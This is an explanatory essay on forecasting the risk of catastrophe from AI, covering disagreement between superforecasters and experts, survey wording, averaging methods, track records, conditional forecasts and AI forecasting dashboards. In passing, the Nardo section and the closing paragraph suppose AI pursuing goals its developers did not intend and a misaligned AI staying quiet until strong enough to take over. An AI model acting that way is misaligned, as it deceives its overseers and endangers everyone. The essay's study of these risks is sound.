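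Estimates rose overall, but some groups moved further than others. All the groups began with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain the difference. A first encounter with the arguments can apparently shift someone by about ten points, at least in a receptive audience. Later encounters have much less effect, presumably because people have already decided what they think of the arguments. The institute's participants had all passed that stage before their project began.

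### Why debate did not bring agreement

Different starting points explain much of the result, even if nobody was stubborn. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, a concerned person puts it at 25%, and both agree that a piece of evidence is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should move to 0.3% and the concerned person to 50%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are now twice as far apart in percentage points. To bring the skeptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe, and no argument on a forum is nearly that strong.

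The groups' starting points are harder to explain. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on thriving next to something much smarter than they are. Neither comparison fits AI well, because earlier technologies could not plan and the animals that died out had not designed humans.

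Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. This difference seems real but easy to exaggerate. The skeptics' own case, that a long series of things must go wrong, is also a theory with several steps. Koçak and colleagues found that on Fridman's podcast, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.9 and 5.5.

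In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments simply because it predicts a break with history, whereas a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe.

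The participants were unlikely to change their minds. The skeptics had already been through four months of the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so the organizers had in effect selected people whom these arguments had failed to persuade. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living. The project is good evidence that informed disagreement can survive a long and mostly civil discussion. But because it had only 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, it provides little evidence about how a typical researcher or voter would respond to such a discussion.

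Social influence is the most uncomfortable explanation, and the results fit it. Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would ignore it if alignment researchers changed theirs. The organizers think participants probably trusted their peers' reasoning and assumed that anything able to convince those peers would be good evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

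That is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but it works only if the peers look at the evidence for themselves. If each member of a group waits for the others to revise their estimates, all of them can keep their old ones long after the evidence has changed.

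## Why the estimates are hard to pin down

Forecasters usually settle disagreements by waiting to see what happens. After a year of daily rain forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance. The skeptics and the concerned group had no such record to appeal to because AI has never taken over the world, and nobody would survive to check a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

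### No agreed class of past cases

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways to defend a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past cases, calculate the probability from a reliable theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

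Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. With AI, the choice of comparison matters far more. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies a one in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. But around 70% of North America's genera of large mammals died out within a few thousand years of humans arriving, though a changing climate may have contributed. Before considering any evidence about AI, someone who thinks of humanity as an ordinary species will start from about 0.01%, while someone who thinks of it as a species meeting a cleverer one will start from about 70%.

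Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, thinks forecasters can usefully compare even unusual events to some class of past events. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to other failed negotiations or to other withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this for politics, but they think the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

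Researchers have no model for AI catastrophe like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one should happen without ever having observed one. Work on a similar model for AI is at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists questions that such a model would have to answer.

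### How wording changes the answers

That leaves judgment, which varies with how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put three versions of one question to different groups of AI researchers. All three versions were about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
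| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Of the two questions without a deadline, the one in the bottom row should have the lower probability, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. But its median is 10%, twice the other question's 5%. Naming a mechanism probably makes the event easier to imagine, and people tend to think events they can imagine are more likely. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk.

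The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect among members of the public. When it asked for a percentage, the median person put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The examples may have caused much of the drop by suggesting that tiny numbers were normal answers. But asking for a percentage also nudges people toward larger numbers, because hardly anyone would think to write 0.000007%. Trained forecasters may be harder to sway than the public. Still, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters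 and experts think about existential risks*).

An answer's meaning can also change when it is reported. In one LEAP question, experts estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. Their average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But if every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it close to zero. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

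### What an average does to very different answers

Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, but a quarter were 0.25% or lower and a quarter were 12% or higher.

When answers differ this much, the choice of average can affect the combined estimate more than any one forecaster's beliefs do. The table shows five invented forecasters. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of their answers.

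| Answers | Median | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 50% | 0.4% | 10.7% | 0.14% |
| The same, but the highest is 90% | 0.4% | 18.7% | 0.16% |
| The same as the top row, but the lowest is one in a trillion | 0.4% | 10.7% | 0.009% |

The ordinary mean of a group's estimates depends almost entirely on the most worried person, which is why the mean in AI Impacts' survey was about three times the median for the same question. The geometric mean depends heavily on the least worried person, even though few people could explain why they chose one in a million over one in a trillion. The median is stable because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, but it also hides the fact that somebody expects disaster.

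Ross was right that a person who is unsure which of several risk estimates is correct should act on their ordinary mean, but that rule doesn't settle how to combine the opinions of different people, some of whom may know more than others. Survey forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a similar problem. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment.

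### Why waiting and track records help so little

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If people are still alive in 2036, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should then favor the second by only 53% to 47%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record on other questions whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million disaster. Showing reliably that the second forecaster is worse would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and results, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic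 score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

These enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor assume true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters give different answers on only one question in a hundred. A test that used only very unlikely events would be much quicker. If a forecaster's 1% estimates for 300 unrelated disasters were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. But ruling out an estimate of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 disasters. Someone who is good at forecasting earthquakes and bank failures may also be bad at forecasting AI.

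Forecasters who do well on short-range questions can learn the wrong habits for long-range ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that long-range questions give forecasters no quick feedback and that methods which work over months may mislead them over decades. A person who always bets that nothing dramatic will happen in the next three months will usually win, but someone making the same bet over 75 years would have been wrong about nuclear weapons, the internet and the fall of the Soviet Union.

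### The forecasts that people could check

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
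| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't establish that they are also right about extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

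Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

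The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. A reader therefore can't use accuracy on the short-run questions to choose between the optimists and the pessimists. But 38 questions are too few to rank people precisely, and most participants had similar scores, so the institute could easily have missed a modest link between accuracy and views on risk. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of AGI by then. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

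Newer forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

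AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

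Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them were about benchmarks. Forecasters did better on questions about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may even prove too high.

### Why being right about speed does not settle doom

People who underestimated AI's progress should expect AGI sooner, but timing explains only part of the disagreement about doom. Even if they had accepted the experts' timeline, the superforecasters would have put the chance of extinction far lower than the experts did.

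The same surprise can also support opposite conclusions. A pessimist can argue that because AI excelled at mathematics decades earlier than expected, superintelligence may also arrive before anyone is ready. Kapoor and colleagues can point out that the economy did not change much as a result, as one would expect if people and organizations set the pace. Neither side has to change its view on whether a superintelligence would want to take over.

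Forecasters who predicted AI's capabilities well have been worse at predicting how people respond. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and was mostly wrong about both. *AI 2027* has been roughly right about the technology so far, but it was wrong that China would have brought its AI companies' work together by mid-2026, since those companies still compete.

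David's estimate of doom depended mainly on whether people would respond effectively, so for someone like him, forecasters' good record on benchmarks addresses the less important part of the question. Nardo also credits the same forecasters with anticipating misalignment, which is more relevant. But they anticipated that AI would pursue goals its developers did not intend, and the incidents of 2026 are consistent with either a catastrophe or a long series of manageable failures.

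### Conditions that nobody may ever test

Many estimates of AI risk depend on a condition that may never be met. Some XPT forecasts assume that somebody will build AGI by 2070, and they can't be tested if nobody does. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence soon, but they want governments to prevent that. If governments halted development and humanity survived, they could credit the halt, but a skeptic could still argue that it had been unnecessary.

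A conditional forecast can mislead even when its condition comes true. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes that a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and persist afterwards. A forecaster would be right to say that the economy is more likely to be bad if the opposition wins, but this does not mean that voting for the opposition harms the economy.

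AI regulation has the same problem. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and restrictions halve the risk either way. Governments are more likely to adopt them if AI shows signs of being dangerous.

| | Chance of restrictions | Risk with restrictions | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| **What a conditional forecast would give** | | **12.2%** | **7.6%** |

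The chance of catastrophe given a policy can differ from the policy's effect on that chance. Suppose restrictions halve the risk, from 30% to 15% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it isn't. Suppose also that governments are more likely to adopt restrictions when AI is dangerous, so the chance that it is dangerous is 80% if they adopt them and 20% if they don't. The forecast is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1% = 12.2% with restrictions and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6% without them. A minister who read these two figures as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that restrictions increase the risk.

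A better forecast would separate the dangerous case from the safe one, as the upper rows do. But there are many such background facts, and just ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. Few human forecasters would estimate them all. Alexander thinks AI models might, because they don't get bored and could easily make an extra thousand estimates. They would still have to identify which facts matter.

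### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers may study probabilities of AI catastrophe and that companies may use them privately, but they object to governments acting on them. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a P(doom) deserves the same response. A government that stopped people from releasing AI models because a forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could not explain to those people why the figure wasn't 0.01%.

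Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting, and the community around them then reinforces the fear. The logarithmic score also discourages very low estimates, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but leaving those reasons out means their essay can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

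They advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The reply is sound, because ruling out every measure that helps only when the risk is large amounts to assuming that it is small.

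The economist Tim Harford doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he observes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total might have been accurate and still useless, because they hadn't considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A P(doom) figure can also leave out what matters, since two people can reach 28.5% for opposite reasons.

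Karger responds to such doubts by arguing that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. When Congress holds a hearing on AI risk, it assumes the risk is big enough to be worth its time. A published estimate at least gives people something to disagree with. He compares these estimates to inflation forecasts, which economists have collected from professional forecasters since the 1960s.

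A government's refusal to act can also imply an upper limit on its estimate of the risk. Suppose a government normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, and a measure costing $100 billion would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. The measure is worth buying if it saves at least 10,000 lives in expectation, which it does if the risk is at least one in 80,000. A government that rejects it purely because the danger is too small must think the risk is below one in 80,000.

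Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, with billions of lives at stake, a guess with almost no evidence behind it can justify nearly any expense. By the same arithmetic, a $10 trillion measure that halved the risk would be worth buying even if the risk were only one in 4,000. In such cases the dispute should be about whether the measure would halve the risk, and no one can tell that from a P(doom). Karger partly agrees, since he thinks policymakers can more easily rely on analysts who explain how something would happen than on an unexplained number from a crowd.

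### AI models as forecasters

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts are updated every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

AIRO's main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. At launch, the Forecasting Research Institute published the median of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

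| Deadline | AI causes the catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The 6% for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' figure. It is the median of four models' estimates, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, so the other two estimates must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's. A different choice of models could therefore give a noticeably different total. Harford, writing soon after the launch, put AIRO's figure for 2050 at under 5%. If he copied it correctly, it had fallen by at least a point within weeks.

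The agreement among the other three models is also weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models and trained them on much of the same writing. The models can also look up surveys of human experts before they answer, so they may partly be repeating the estimates that people hoped they would improve on. They are also forecasting the behavior of systems like themselves, and their developers have reason to shape what they say about that.

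The case for taking AIRO seriously is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a summer forecasting tournament, and the institute had found them statistically level with skilled humans on its own benchmark. Both tests use questions that resolve soon enough to be scored.

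Most of what an estimate of doom requires is on Alexander's list of things researchers still have to test. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there told him that models have improved since but are probably still worse than top superforecasters. AIRO already relies on conditional forecasts. On the condition that AI improves faster over the next six months than each model predicted, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, but nobody knows whether that factor is accurate.

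Causal forecasts are harder to test because history happens only once. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to see what the decision caused. They can then check whether a model predicted those effects. Success would show that the model can distinguish causes from coincidences, at least in a world with fixed rules.

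The most important gap may be in forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI, as the humans do. Some experts told Alexander that they see no real problem, since even good forecasters are sometimes surprised.

AIRO will get some feedback on its forecasts, because they include smaller harms, such as AI incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from these. We could with asteroids, because physics connects small impacts to large ones, but for AI the connection is a guess. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be 8,000 times as deadly as an incident that killed 100,000. If frequency fell in proportion to the death toll, the catastrophe would be 8,000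 times as rare, but if frequency fell with the square root of the death toll, it would be only about 90 times as rare. A misaligned AI that caused no trouble until it was strong enough to take over would fit neither pattern.
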